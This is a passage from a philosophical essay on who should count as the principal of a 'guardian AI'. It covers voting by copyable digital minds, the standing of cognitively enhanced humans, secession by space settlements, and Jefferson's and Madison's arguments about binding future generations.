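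"Practical reasons" could become an excuse for keeping digital minds as a lower caste. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers a useful test, which is whether we would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, so a comparable limit on digital minds looks fair. But denying the vote to a digital mind that had never copied itself would probably fail the test, because few people would accept denying it to a human merely for being able to make copies.

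### From one mind to eight billion

Copying is the most serious practical reason for treating digital voters differently. Suppose a digital mind copies itself once a day, and so does every copy. There are 1,024 of them after 10 days, about a million after 20 days and about 8.6 billion after 33 days. The last figure is more than the number of humans alive today, and half of those minds were created on the final day.

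Every copy needs hardware to run on, which would slow the process down. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital populations to grow until they reach such limits, but they also note that companies can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for it. Slower growth would mostly delay the point at which copies outnumber today's humans. If the copies of a single mind doubled once a year, they would reach that point in 33 years, well within a human lifetime.

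A much smaller number of copies can decide a close vote. In the 30-year case, 80 of the 200 persons supported the inspection proposal. If one of the digital minds in favour made 41 copies of itself and each copy voted the same way, the proposal would pass with 121 votes out of 241. At one doubling a day, the copying would take less than a week. An opponent could make copies as well, and the result would then depend on who had the resources to make more, the kind of contest that Shulman and Bostrom want constitutions to prevent.

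Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one ..." Reliability matters because a faction would gain little from creating copies that made up their own minds. But digital minds could come to dominate an electorate even if nobody planned it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital majority to control taxes, welfare payments and property law. A constitution could exempt some of these matters from voting, but the majority would still control everything else.

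Shulman and Bostrom mention that a government could regulate the creation of digital minds by issuing a limited number of permits, or by requiring anyone who creates a mind to put up enough money in advance to support it. Enforcement is harder, because a single hidden data centre could produce a very large number of minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. A guardian AI that could inspect data centres without notice, as the council wants in the 30-year case, could enforce such a limit. But whoever allocated the permits would also decide which parts of the electorate could grow.

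### What is there to count?

A government has to decide what counts as one digital mind before it can change its voting rule. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person.

How to count copies may depend on the purpose of counting. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things equal, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, which gives anyone concerned with welfare a reason to count each running copy. But they also compare copies to the stages of a human life. We hold a 40-year-old responsible for what she did at 30, and two recent copies may resemble each other more closely than she resembles her younger self. They therefore suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation, and this is a reason to count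 related copies as a group when the concern is responsibility.

The number of digital minds might also change without anyone being born or dying. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report that experts raised difficulties such as parallel instances of one program, minds that merge or lose memories, minds that move between machines, and dormant copies that run only occasionally. Suppose a mind splits into four on Monday to study four subjects, and the four merge again on Friday. It could claim four votes in an election on Wednesday but only one on Saturday.

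Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add a requirement that could exclude some of these cases. Rawls described people as exercising the moral powers over a complete life, so a chatbot instance that lasts a few minutes may not be a person, even if it is sentient. This requirement might exclude a copy that someone starts on the morning of an election and deletes that night, but it does not specify how long a copy has to last.

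### Rules for counting copies

One possible rule gives one vote to each lineage, meaning an original mind and all its direct and indirect copies, so that copying adds no votes. Suppose the 90 digital minds in the 30-year case descend from ten originals, with nine minds in each lineage. Of the 20 that support the inspections, 18 make up two complete lineages, and the other two are in separate lineages where every other member is opposed. If each lineage votes with its majority, two support the inspections and eight oppose them. Adding the human vote of 60 to 50 gives 62 to 58 in favour, so the proposal passes even though 70 of the 90 digital minds oppose it.

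Giving each lineage a single vote is hard to defend if its members have lived apart for decades and have different jobs, friends and opinions. Copying could also still decide how a lineage votes. A lone supporter with eight relatives on the other side could make eight copies of itself and win the lineage's internal vote by nine to eight. A developer could also avoid the rule by training a new mind with the same political loyalties, which would count as the start of its own lineage because it is not a copy.

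Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. If one mind becomes 64 and they share equally, each has 1/64 of a vote and the total stays at one. This removes the direct gain from copying oneself. It may also be fair to the copies at first, since each remembers deciding to make copies. That justification seems weaker after they have lived separate lives for 30 years, and human parents don't give up part of their vote when their children turn 18.

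Dividing votes also creates new incentives to do harm. When someone deletes one copy, the others gain voting power, much as the survivors on a fixed list do when a member dies. Someone could also steal a copy of an opponent's mind, make 63 altered versions of it, and control 63/64 of the opponent's vote, unless officials could tell which copies were unauthorised. The rule also doesn't cover minds that a company builds from scratch. The company has no vote to share, so the new minds get either no votes or a full vote each, and if they get full votes, a faction can hire the company to build voters who support it.

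A waiting period would at least stop anyone from winning next month's election by making copies. Most countries already make people wait until they are 18 to vote. But children wait because they need time to mature, and a copy of an adult mind is mature from the start. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that economic pressure could lead owners to delete digital minds frequently and replace them with newer ones. Under an 18-year wait, many capable minds might be deleted before they could vote.

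The law would also have to specify whether it counts calendar years or years of the mind's own experience. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would have 18 years of experience, and could vote, in less than a week. If the law counted calendar years, the same mind would live through 18,000 years of experience before it could vote. A patient faction could get around either version by creating its voters early. If it doubled their number every day, half of them would reach voting age on the same day, 18 years later.

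Finally, a copy could get its own vote once it had diverged enough from the original. This fits the intuition that a duplicate made a minute ago adds no new point of view, while one that has lived apart for 30 years probably does. But humans don't have to differ from anyone to get a vote, since identical twins who agree about everything still get one each.

The test would also be easy to game. If officials compared memories, a faction could give each copy a different hobby and leave its politics unchanged, and in the 30-year case 41 such copies would be enough. If they compared political opinions, copies could disagree about minor matters and still vote together on the inspections. Caviola and Saad note that shared training data and designs could make many digital minds behave alike, so a strict test might also exclude minds that nobody had copied. Any version of the test would require officials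 to examine voters' minds closely. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it is disrespectful to make a prospective citizen's standing depend on this kind of examination, and few humans would agree to have an official compare their memories with a relative's before each election.

A combination of rules would probably work better than any one of them. For instance, copies could begin by sharing one vote, and each copy's share could then grow to a full vote over several decades. This would stop a faction from gaining votes quickly by copying, without permanently denying copies a full vote. But a faction prepared to wait could still gain votes this way, so the compromise also needs a limit on creation or a cap on any one group's share of the vote. Bostrom and Shulman present voting reform and limits on creation as alternatives, but a government that wanted to give long-lived copies full votes might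 well need both.

### What the public might accept

Under a chain of succession, the existing members would have to approve any of these changes, so their views on digital minds matter. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI research and policy, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a 20% chance that someone would create such a system by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

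Participants then imagined the world ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it was based on machine learning and appeared by 2040. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds existed, 50% would want to give them basic protection from harm, and 30% would want to give them civil rights as well. Only a tenth of the 50 people who answered the civil rights question expected a majority to support such rights. The median participant saw a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently demand civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote.

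These are forecasts of public opinion, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The question about citizens' support for civil rights used self-ownership as its example, so support for an equal vote could be lower than 30%. The survey also leaves out the unfeeling persons that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, because its definition of digital minds requires experience.

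The public may expect conscious AI about as soon as researchers do. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median estimate among both AI researchers and the US public was a 50% chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050. That finding covers when people expect digital minds, not whether they would want to share an electorate with them.

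Digital minds could also become numerous before opinion shifts. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey was that, within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Suppose that 30% of humans wanted to give digital minds the vote, and that every digital mind agreed. The motion would fail if only humans voted, but if digital minds voted too, it would pass once there were more than 40 of them for every 100 humans. With 8 billion humans, the mind that doubles daily would reach that point on day 32.

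## Enhanced humans and space settlements: when one constituency becomes several

Digital minds would enlarge the council's constituency if the council admitted them. Human enhancement could shrink the constituency, because people with much greater abilities might come to regard ordinary adults as unfit to vote. Settlements in space could split it, because people who live far from Earth may reject a council that Earth dominates. With both enhancement and space settlement, everyone involved could be descended from the humans who authorised the council.

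### Raising the standard of competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether a cognitively enhanced majority could rightfully restrict the freedom of people who stayed as they are now. Bostrom and Savulescu (2009), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise his argument, and Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes several of its main passages. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Equal civil rights don't depend on equal intelligence. People's abilities already differ widely, and egalitarians claim only that all competent adults should have the same civic status.
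2. Societies restrict the rights of adults whom they consider mentally incompetent. They may bar these adults from voting or from making certain financial decisions, and they sometimes limit their freedom of movement.
3. Competence depends partly on a person's surroundings. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on some farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities.
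4. An enhanced majority would also arrange society to suit itself, and ordinary adults might then make dangerous mistakes in everyday life.
5. The majority could therefore restrict ordinary adults' rights in order to protect them, on the same grounds that people accept today.

Wikler's own answer is "In a word: yes", although Bostrom and Savulescu describe it as tentative and limited to certain circumstances.

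The argument depends mainly on the third step. Wikler distinguishes a relativistic view, on which a person's civic status depends on how they compare with others, from a threshold view, on which it depends on having enough ability. Ordinary humans could lose status even on the threshold view, although they would keep their abilities however clever other people became. If "enough" means enough to cope with a society's institutions, the majority raises the threshold whenever it makes those institutions more demanding. Suppose a law lets a court appoint a guardian for anyone who can't manage their own money. If managing money came to require comparing thousand-page contracts in a few minutes, the same law would cover nearly everyone alive today.

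*Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023) replies on classical liberal grounds that competent people may restrict incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to people of normal ability. This reply needs a fixed standard of competence, which Wikler rejects in his third step. A liberal could define competence as the ability to understand and weigh the reasons that bear on one's own life, whatever institutions the majority has built. The majority would then have to keep those institutions usable, or help people use them.

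The second step is also open to challenge. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. If support is the right response today, it would also be right for ordinary humans in an enhanced society, and their highly intelligent neighbours should be good at providing it.

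Protecting people seems a better reason for restricting their investments than for taking away their vote, because a bad investment can ruin the investor, whereas a single vote hardly ever harms the voter. An enhanced majority that wanted to exclude ordinary voters would therefore need another argument, for example that these voters slow decisions or make them worse for everyone.

### Equal status without equal power

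In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than people already have. Gray (2020) explains in *Radical Enhancement as a Moral Status De-Enhancer* that Buchanan assumes all beings with the abilities sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. The most important of these abilities is mutual accountability, which involves giving other people reasons and responding to theirs. On this view, greater ability doesn't raise anyone's status further, just as everyone who reaches Rawls's threshold of moral powers is an equal citizen.

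Critics find this threshold suspiciously convenient. Gray reports Stan Husi's objection that losing some rationality could drop a being below the threshold and greatly reduce its status, while gaining the same amount would make no difference. Nicholas Agar observes that people already rank persons above animals and animals above rocks, and he sees little reason to expect the ranking to stop with us. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect is committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced people. Gray instead thinks enhanced people would have a lower moral status than ours, because he expects them to gain direct control over their mental states, which would make them less vulnerable than we are.

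Husi's asymmetry seems less strange when compared with other thresholds. A driver who passes the test with a perfect score gets the same licence as one who barely passes. Buchanan's threshold is at least defensible, and he can fairly ask his critics to describe a being with higher status.

But equal moral status doesn't guarantee political power, and Buchanan doesn't claim that it does. He compares ordinary humans to people who can play only the children's game Go Fish, and enhanced humans to bridge players. The bridge players may leave the others out of their game without thinking that they matter less. Similarly, enhanced people might cooperate in ways that ordinary humans couldn't join, and exclude them or treat them paternalistically while still regarding them as moral equals. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) suggests that since we are usually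 thought to have a right to political institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand, beings much more capable than us might have a right to institutions that we can't understand. He counts this as a possible harm of enhancement, but doubts that such harms obviously outweigh benefits such as faster scientific progress.

The card game is an imperfect comparison because people who don't play bridge aren't bound by the result. Ordinary humans would have to live under the enhanced majority's decisions, which a guardian AI might enforce. Under the all-subjected principle, they would therefore have a claim to a say, even if they contributed little to the discussion.

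The 30-year case shows how enhancement could shrink a constituency. Suppose the founders defined it as "all competent adult humans". At year 30, 60 of the 110 humans support the inspections. Suppose also that 70 of the 110 are enhanced, and that the supporters are 30 enhanced humans and 30 of the 40 unenhanced ones. The enhanced majority gradually makes public life more complicated, until the courts rule the other 40 incompetent. The constituency falls from 110 to 70, support falls from 55% to 43%, and the proposal fails.

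Nobody has died, changed their mind or rewritten the founding document. Every court ruling might be lawful, so an AI that checked only whether each step was lawful would accept the new constituency. The 40 would still have interests that count, but, like children, they would have other people speaking for them.

### Where "human" ends

Membership rules could also exclude enhanced people. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) distinguishes moderate enhancements, after which society still regards someone as human, from extreme ones that lead other people to doubt it, such as having a consciousness that arises from a network of organic and artificial parts in several places. She expects challenges to extremely enhanced people's right to vote, but also warns that unenhanced people could lose theirs if enhancement became normal. She proposes that both groups vote directly and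 help design the system, because it isn't enough for legitimacy that one group grants the other a vote.

An AI that had to exclude people who were "no longer human" would need to know when they stopped being human. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that abilities vary continuously, both across a population and over one person's life. Suppose a woman improves her memory by 5% a year. After one year her friends might not notice, but after 47 years her memory would be about ten times as good. The AI would have to either identify the upgrade that ended her humanity and explain why the one before it didn't, or keep counting her as human however many upgrades she had.

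*Weak Transhumanism* suggests that an enhancement is probably radical if it leads to a serious debate about whether the person's moral status has changed. It treats such a debate only as a sign, since the ability to run at 100 miles an hour would be a radical enhancement but would hardly start one. The test might help a historian, but it would be a risky rule for an AI, because a faction could start a debate about its opponents' humanity to have them removed from the constituency.

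Biology doesn't provide a clear line either. Biologists commonly count two animals as the same species if they can breed together. In California, populations of *Ensatina* salamanders form a ring around the Central Valley. Neighbouring populations generally interbreed, but where the two ends of the ring meet in the south, they mostly don't. Enhanced humans could form a similar series over time, in which each generation can have children with the one before it, but later generations can't have children with the first.

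Laws often draw sharp lines through gradual changes, as when they set the voting age at 18. That line works fairly well because nearly everyone eventually crosses it and officials can easily check a date of birth. But many people might never cross a line between humans and enhanced humans, and the majority on one side would gain votes by moving it.

A better rule might be that no member loses their place by accepting or refusing enhancement. This would protect both the woman with the improved memory and her unenhanced neighbour, without requiring the AI to decide what either had become. It wouldn't determine which people born later count as members. A rule that admitted every descendant of a human would cover them, but it would also admit descendants who had almost nothing in common with us, and it would leave open whether a digital copy of a human brain is a descendant.

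### Jurisdiction and distance

Enhancement could divide people who live near each other. Space settlement would separate people physically, and might also encourage enhancement, since settlers would have good reason to alter their bodies to withstand radiation or low gravity.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement on activities in space, ties settlements to states on Earth. Under Article VI, states are internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel, including on another planet. If the United States registered one Martian habitat and Japan registered its neighbour, each country would have jurisdiction over its own habitat,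 and the treaty would not create a common electorate for the two.

These rules suit crews better than permanent populations. A habitat that settlers build from Martian rock was not launched from Earth, and a child born there is not obviously "personnel". Article II bars states from claiming territory on Mars, so a government on Earth could not settle the question by annexing the land. In 2020, SpaceX's terms of service for its Starlink internet service included a clause in which customers recognised Mars as a "free planet" over which no Earth-based government has authority. A private contract can't release the United States from its duty to supervise SpaceX, but the clause suggests that settlers and their employers might dispute control from Earth.

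The treaty is also relevant to the inspections in the 30-year case. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on other planets to visitors from other states party to the treaty, but they must give reasonable advance notice. The council wants to inspect without notice, so it would need new powers.

Distance creates a separate problem because radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on the planets' positions. The Sun also disrupts communication for about two weeks roughly every two years. A guardian on Mars that asked the council for permission to seal a laboratory could wait 45 minutes for an answer, by which time a leak might have spread. The guardian would need standing orders and someone on Mars with the authority to interpret them.

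An AI near Neptune would wait about eight hours for Earth to answer a question. At Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, it would wait about eight and a half years. An AI there could still be carrying out the orders of a council that voters had removed four years earlier, with no way of knowing. A rule to obey "the current council" would have to specify whether that means the council in office on Earth or the latest one the AI has heard from.

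### When a settlement may leave

If settlers no longer want the council to govern them, do they have a right to leave? Political philosophers have developed two main theories of secession.

Under the first theory, a group may secede only as a remedy for serious injustice. Allen Buchanan, who also wrote about enhancement, is its best-known defender. The injustices he lists include large-scale violations of human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of agreements that gave a region self-government. Settlers who had merely lost a vote on inspections would therefore have no right to leave. They might have one if the council had promised them self-government and repeatedly broken that promise.

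The second theory allows a group to secede by choice, even if no one has wronged it. Harry Beran bases this right on consent, and argues that if a territory may leave by majority vote, areas within it may also vote to leave the new state. Christopher Heath Wellman adds the condition that both the seceding group and the state it leaves must be able to perform the functions that justify having a state, such as protecting people's rights. In the 30-year case, 18 of the 20 Mars-born oppose the inspections, so they could probably win a vote to leave, but they would still have to meet Wellman's condition.

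Supporters of the remedial theory worry that an easy right to leave would let a region threaten secession whenever it lost a vote. They also fear that governments would refuse regions self-government if that made secession easier. Supporters of free choice reply that a state shouldn't be able to keep peaceful people under its authority just because it hasn't abused them. Many countries now allow divorce without proof of wrongdoing, and ending a political union may seem no harder to justify.

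Two things strengthen the settlers' case. First, a common objection to secession on Earth is that it takes part of the state's territory, but under the current treaty no state could own land on Mars, though governments and companies would still own much of the equipment that kept settlers alive. Second, under the remedial theory, someone must judge whether an injustice has occurred. If the council decides, it judges its own conduct, and a guardian AI that obeys the council would enforce the verdict.

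In 1998, the Supreme Court of Canada found that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that a clear vote for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. A similar duty to negotiate would give the Mars-born more influence than their 20 votes alone would, without allowing them to end every shared safeguard as soon as they voted to leave.

### Leaving the electorate but not the guardian's reach

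Suppose the Mars-born do leave, and their new government orders the guardian AI to stop its inspections. A laboratory on Mars might still develop a pathogen that reaches Earth on a cargo ship, or settlers might push an asteroid towards Earth. If the guardian stops at the new border, it can't protect humanity from catastrophes that begin beyond it, but if it keeps inspecting, it governs people who have withdrawn their consent.

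Secession could even leave the Mars-born settlers worse off. Once they leave, support for the inspections among the remaining human voters rises from 55% to 64%. The settlers can no longer vote against the policy, but the guardian can still board their ships.

The council could claim a right of self-defence. Earth may use force to stop an asteroid from striking it, even if it has no general authority over the people who sent it. This argument strongly supports acting against a specific threat, but gives weaker support for searching every ship without grounds for suspicion. Raz's service conception might give the council wider authority over the settlers, though probably not over local experts, who may understand a Martian laboratory better than anyone on Earth.

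The council could also rely on treaties, as nuclear inspectors do, but treaties depend on continuing consent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A similar right to withdraw on Mars would let a government end inspections just when it had decided to build something dangerous.

How far the guardian needs to reach depends on the danger. A pandemic on Mars would threaten a country on Earth less than a pandemic in a neighbouring country would, because the months-long journey would act as a quarantine. Separate settlements might make human extinction less likely, since a disease that killed everyone in one place might never reach the others. Distance gives less protection against hostile software, which can travel at the speed of light.

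The most defensible arrangement is probably for the guardian to give up all its powers over a settlement except the power to stop it from endangering outsiders, and to let the settlers help set the inspection rules even after they have left. This still wouldn't be government by consent, but the guardian would do less without the settlers' consent.

### One council, several councils or a federation

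With one shared principal, everyone votes for the same council, and its orders apply everywhere. This leaves no gaps between jurisdictions, and no settlement can order its guardian to shelter a danger that threatens the others. But a small settlement could lose every important vote, and the council would make urgent decisions about places it could reach only after a delay. Anyone who seized the council would also control the guardian everywhere.

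Separate principals would avoid much of this. The AI on Mars could obey a Martian council, which would answer to the people it governs and could respond to an emergency within minutes. If someone captured one council, the others would remain independent. But the councils could come into conflict. Earth's council might order its guardian to inspect a ship while the Martian council ordered another guardian to keep the inspectors away. Two very capable AIs would then have incompatible orders, both from councils with a reasonable claim to legitimacy, and the outcome could depend on which side had the stronger machines.

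In a federation, each settlement would govern its own affairs, while a joint council directed the guardian on dangers that crossed borders. Deciding which dangers those are is difficult because almost any laboratory, spacecraft or large computer could threaten people elsewhere. A joint council that defined its own powers could therefore gradually take over those of the settlements. A court with judges from every settlement might decide disputed cases, though the guardian would need standing orders for emergencies that couldn't wait for a ruling.

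A federation also needs a rule for counting votes. If the joint council gives each human one vote, the inspections pass by 60 votes to 50. If it also requires a majority within each settlement, they fail, because only 2 of the 20 Mars-born support them.

A federation seems the best of these arrangements within the solar system, where even distant settlements could exchange messages with Earth in less than a day. It would work poorly between stars, because a joint council would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from Proxima Centauri. Separate principals would be hard to avoid there, though they might share a few rules that everyone had agreed to before the settlers left.

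### A settlement that outgrows Earth

These arrangements would affect people differently as settlements grew. Suppose a settlement begins with 1% of all people, or one resident for every 99 on Earth, and grows by 5% a year while Earth's population stays the same. After *t* years, it has 1.05^*t* residents for every 99 on Earth, so the two populations are equal when 1.05^*t* = 99. That happens at *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or after about 94 years.

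The change might not seem urgent for the first half-century, since the settlement would have only about 10% of all people at year 50. It would reach one-third at about year 80, half at year 94 and two-thirds at about year 108. If the joint council counted everyone equally, the settlement would go in less than 30 years from being unable to block a two-thirds vote to being able to win one alone.

Growth of 5% a year is faster than the fastest-growing countries have usually managed through births alone, so the settlement would probably need immigration or new reproductive technology. At 2% a year, its population would take 232 years to match Earth's. Immigration could make the populations equal sooner, because each person who moved would also reduce Earth's population. If the settlement grew 5% a year entirely through migration and the total number of people stayed the same, the populations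 would be equal after about 80 years.

Giving Earth and the settlement equal votes on the joint council would only change who benefits at each date. At the start, each settler would have 99 times as much voting power as a person on Earth. The two would have equal power in year 94. If growth continued at the same rate, a person on Earth would have nearly 100 times as much power as a settler by year 188.

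The same reversal applies to secession. At first, Earth's residents might oppose an easy right to leave, because it would let a small settlement escape rules that the majority wanted. A century later, they would be the minority and might want that right themselves. This gives Earth a reason to accept generous terms early, but with present lifespans, nearly all the adults who approved the rule would be dead by the time their descendants needed it.

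## People not yet born: consent that cannot be asked for and consent that can be produced

Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet whether they accept the council's authority. But whoever influences which people or minds come into existence may be able to choose ones that will approve of the council.

### Can the dead bind the living?

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume contrasted humans with silkworms and butterflies, whose generations replace one another all at once. If people lived like that, each new generation could choose its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. But people are born and die every hour, so a new generation can never choose as a body. Hume concluded that newcomers must largely conform to the established constitution for government to be stable.

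Hume also thought that acceptance usually follows power. People obey a new ruler out of fear, then come to regard the ruler's family as lawful because it has ruled for so long. A guardian AI might win acceptance in the same way. People who grew up under it might never think they could refuse it, and Hume held that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person believes the matter depends on their choice.

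Hume's argument gives limited support to an AI that enforces its founders' instructions for centuries. He wanted newcomers to conform because governments are fragile, but a guardian AI might remain stable whether they conformed or not. He also accepted that every human institution needs some innovation. In a state, much of this innovation happens because each generation of officials interprets the old rules a little differently. An AI that applied the founders' words exactly as they meant them would prevent even these small changes.

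Jefferson took the opposite view in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and what it produces but don't own it outright. He argued that if a man could pledge his land for debts that outlasted him, he could consume several generations' income from it, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought a society has only the rights its members have, so a generation can't bind its successors either.

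Because generations overlap, Jefferson needed a date at which one generation's authority ends. He chose the point at which most of the adults alive when a law was made have died. To estimate it, he used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, every constitution and law would expire, and enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

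Jefferson denied that a power to repeal old laws would work as well as having them expire. Factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law can survive after most people have turned against it. The problem would be worse with a guardian AI, because it would keep carrying out an old instruction while people who opposed that instruction struggled to gather the votes to change it.

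On Jefferson's view, the founders' instructions would lapse after about 19 years unless the living renewed them. His figure is the time it takes half the adults to die, so it depends on lifespans. If births are constant and everyone comes of age at *A* and dies at *D*, half of today's adults will be dead in (*D* − *A*)/2 years. That is 30 years if people come of age at 20 and die at 80, but 490 years if they live to 1,000. If the founders were digital minds that never died, their instructions would never lapse, even if newcomers outnumbered them a thousand to one.

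A rule closer to Jefferson's purpose would end an instruction once the people who could have voted on it were no longer a majority of the current members. In a population of immortals that grew by 2% a year, this would happen after about 35 years. In the 30-year case, only 30 of the 100 founders have died, so their instructions are still in force under Jefferson's own rule. Under the revised rule, the instructions have lapsed if all persons count, because the surviving founders are 70 of 200 members. If only humans count, the instructions are still in force, because the survivors are 70 of 110.

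### Madison's reply and Otsuka's alternative

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect people give old institutions, encourage factions, and risk an interregnum, a period with no government. An interregnum would be especially dangerous with a guardian AI. If the AI's instructions expired during a deadlocked vote, it might have no authority to stop a pandemic, and an attacker who knew the expiry date could wait for that day.

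Madison also noticed that obstacles to legislation have the opposite effect when laws expire. Suppose any vote on the guardian's instructions needs a two-thirds majority. If the instructions continue until someone repeals them, just over a third of the members can keep them in force. If they expire unless someone renews them, the same minority can end them. Madison thought the obstacles make repeal a weaker safeguard against oppression in the first case and create a risk of anarchy in the second, because laws that people still need may lapse.

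He also objected on grounds of fairness. He argued that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for the improvements the dead made. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. Obligations can therefore pass from one generation to the next, as long as the burdens don't exceed the benefits.

A guardian AI would be an improvement left by the dead. But if it had saved humanity from extinction, almost any burden would be smaller than that benefit, so under Madison's test the founders could demand nearly anything. Later generations also couldn't decline the guardian's protection. At most, the argument seems to show that they should pay for its upkeep and honour debts incurred to build it, not that they owe obedience.

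Madison also questioned whether Jefferson could do without tacit consent. He thought the majority's right to bind the minority must come from an earlier agreement that everyone accepted, not from a law of nature. Newcomers have made no such agreement, so unless we presume that they accept majority rule, even Jefferson's renewal votes wouldn't bind the losing side.

Jefferson's scheme also leaves out people who come of age between renewal votes. Someone who turns 21 the day after a vote must live under the result for 19 years, and by the end of that period about half of all adults have had no say in it. In *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, Bertram (2004) explains how the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses this gap to argue for a different solution, in which tacit consent counts only if people have a real choice among societies and enough resources to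 choose freely.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, holds that political authority can come only from each person's free, rational and informed consent. Everyone would be entitled to an equally advantageous share of land and other resources. Anyone who rejected the existing governments could declare a plot of land a one-person state, or secede if no ungoverned land was left. Dissenters would then have an option that Hume's passenger lacked, since he woke up on a ship he had never chosen to board and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Otsuka admits that this weakens Hume's objection but does not eliminate it. A person whose family, work and language all belong to one society gives up a great deal by leaving it, however much land she receives.

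Under a guardian AI, people could move between societies but, like the settlers on Mars, they would remain within its reach. Otsuka's view therefore implies that the founders' council would have no authority over a later person who refused it, although the guardian might still stop her from endangering others. Otsuka also thinks a fair rule for acquiring land would make bequests impossible. By similar reasoning, the founders couldn't leave the guardian to heirs of their choice, and everyone born later would have an equal claim to direct it.

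Bertram wonders whether such demanding conditions count against consent theory. The political theorist Jacob Levy, commenting on the essay, thinks no working institution could satisfy Jefferson's version of the theory, so either the theory is wrong or no state is legitimate. Consent theory may still justify a duty for a long-lived guardian to keep asking each generation for its consent. But that duty doesn't protect people born in 300 years from an irreversible decision the council makes today.

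### Who will exist depends on what the council decides

An AI could serve the interests of the unborn without asking them anything, which may make interests a better basis for its authority than consent, but it is hard to say who the unborn are. Each person develops from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child. Any major policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and the effects multiply with each generation. Derek Parfit, who discussed this non-identity problem at length in 1984, asked how many of us would have been born if railways and cars had never existed.

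Suppose the council can let people use up a scarce resource or make them conserve it. Using it up improves life for a century and makes it worse afterwards. After 200 years, nobody alive under one policy would probably have existed under the other. Those who live with the shortage can't say that the council made them worse off, provided their lives are worth living, because they would never have been born if it had chosen conservation.

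The guardian can't first list the people a decision will affect and then ask which option is best for them, because who is on the list depends on which option is chosen. For the same reason, their later approval is poor evidence that the council chose well. People who are glad to be alive have a reason to be glad about whatever policy led to their birth, even if another policy would have led to different people with much better lives.

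The problem is less serious for the all-subjected principle. People born under the guardian will be subject to its coercion whoever they turn out to be, and their claim to a say doesn't depend on comparing their lives with a history in which they don't exist. The founders could protect this claim without knowing who those people will be, for example by requiring that whoever is alive in 200 years be able to replace the council. But such a rule wouldn't help the guardian compare a large future population with a smaller, happier one.

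### If possible people could vote

In a paper in Bowman's collection, Gustaf Arrhenius works out what would happen if every possible future person had a "guardian angel" who voted in that person's interests. Each vote would be weighted by what was at stake for the person, so if their welfare would be *a* under one option and *b* under another, the weight would be |*a* − *b*|.

Some people would exist under only one of the options, so the weights depend on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If it can, Arrhenius takes a person's stake to be their whole welfare in the option where they exist. Suppose option A leads to 10 people with a welfare of 90 each, and option B leads to 1,000 different people with a welfare of 1 each. The angels give A a weight of 900 and B a weight of 1,000, so B wins.

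Even if the living also vote, B wins if it leads to enough people. If 100 people alive today would each lose 5 units of welfare under B, A's total rises to 1,400, but B still wins if it leads to 1,401 people instead of 1,000. Arrhenius shows that, on his assumptions, this procedure always ranks options by total welfare. It therefore leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives.

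If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, people who would exist under only one option have nothing at stake, and their angels are indifferent. The decision then belongs to those who will exist either way, mostly people alive now. Arrhenius expects that present people would "rule the world", since most future people's existence depends on some decision or other.

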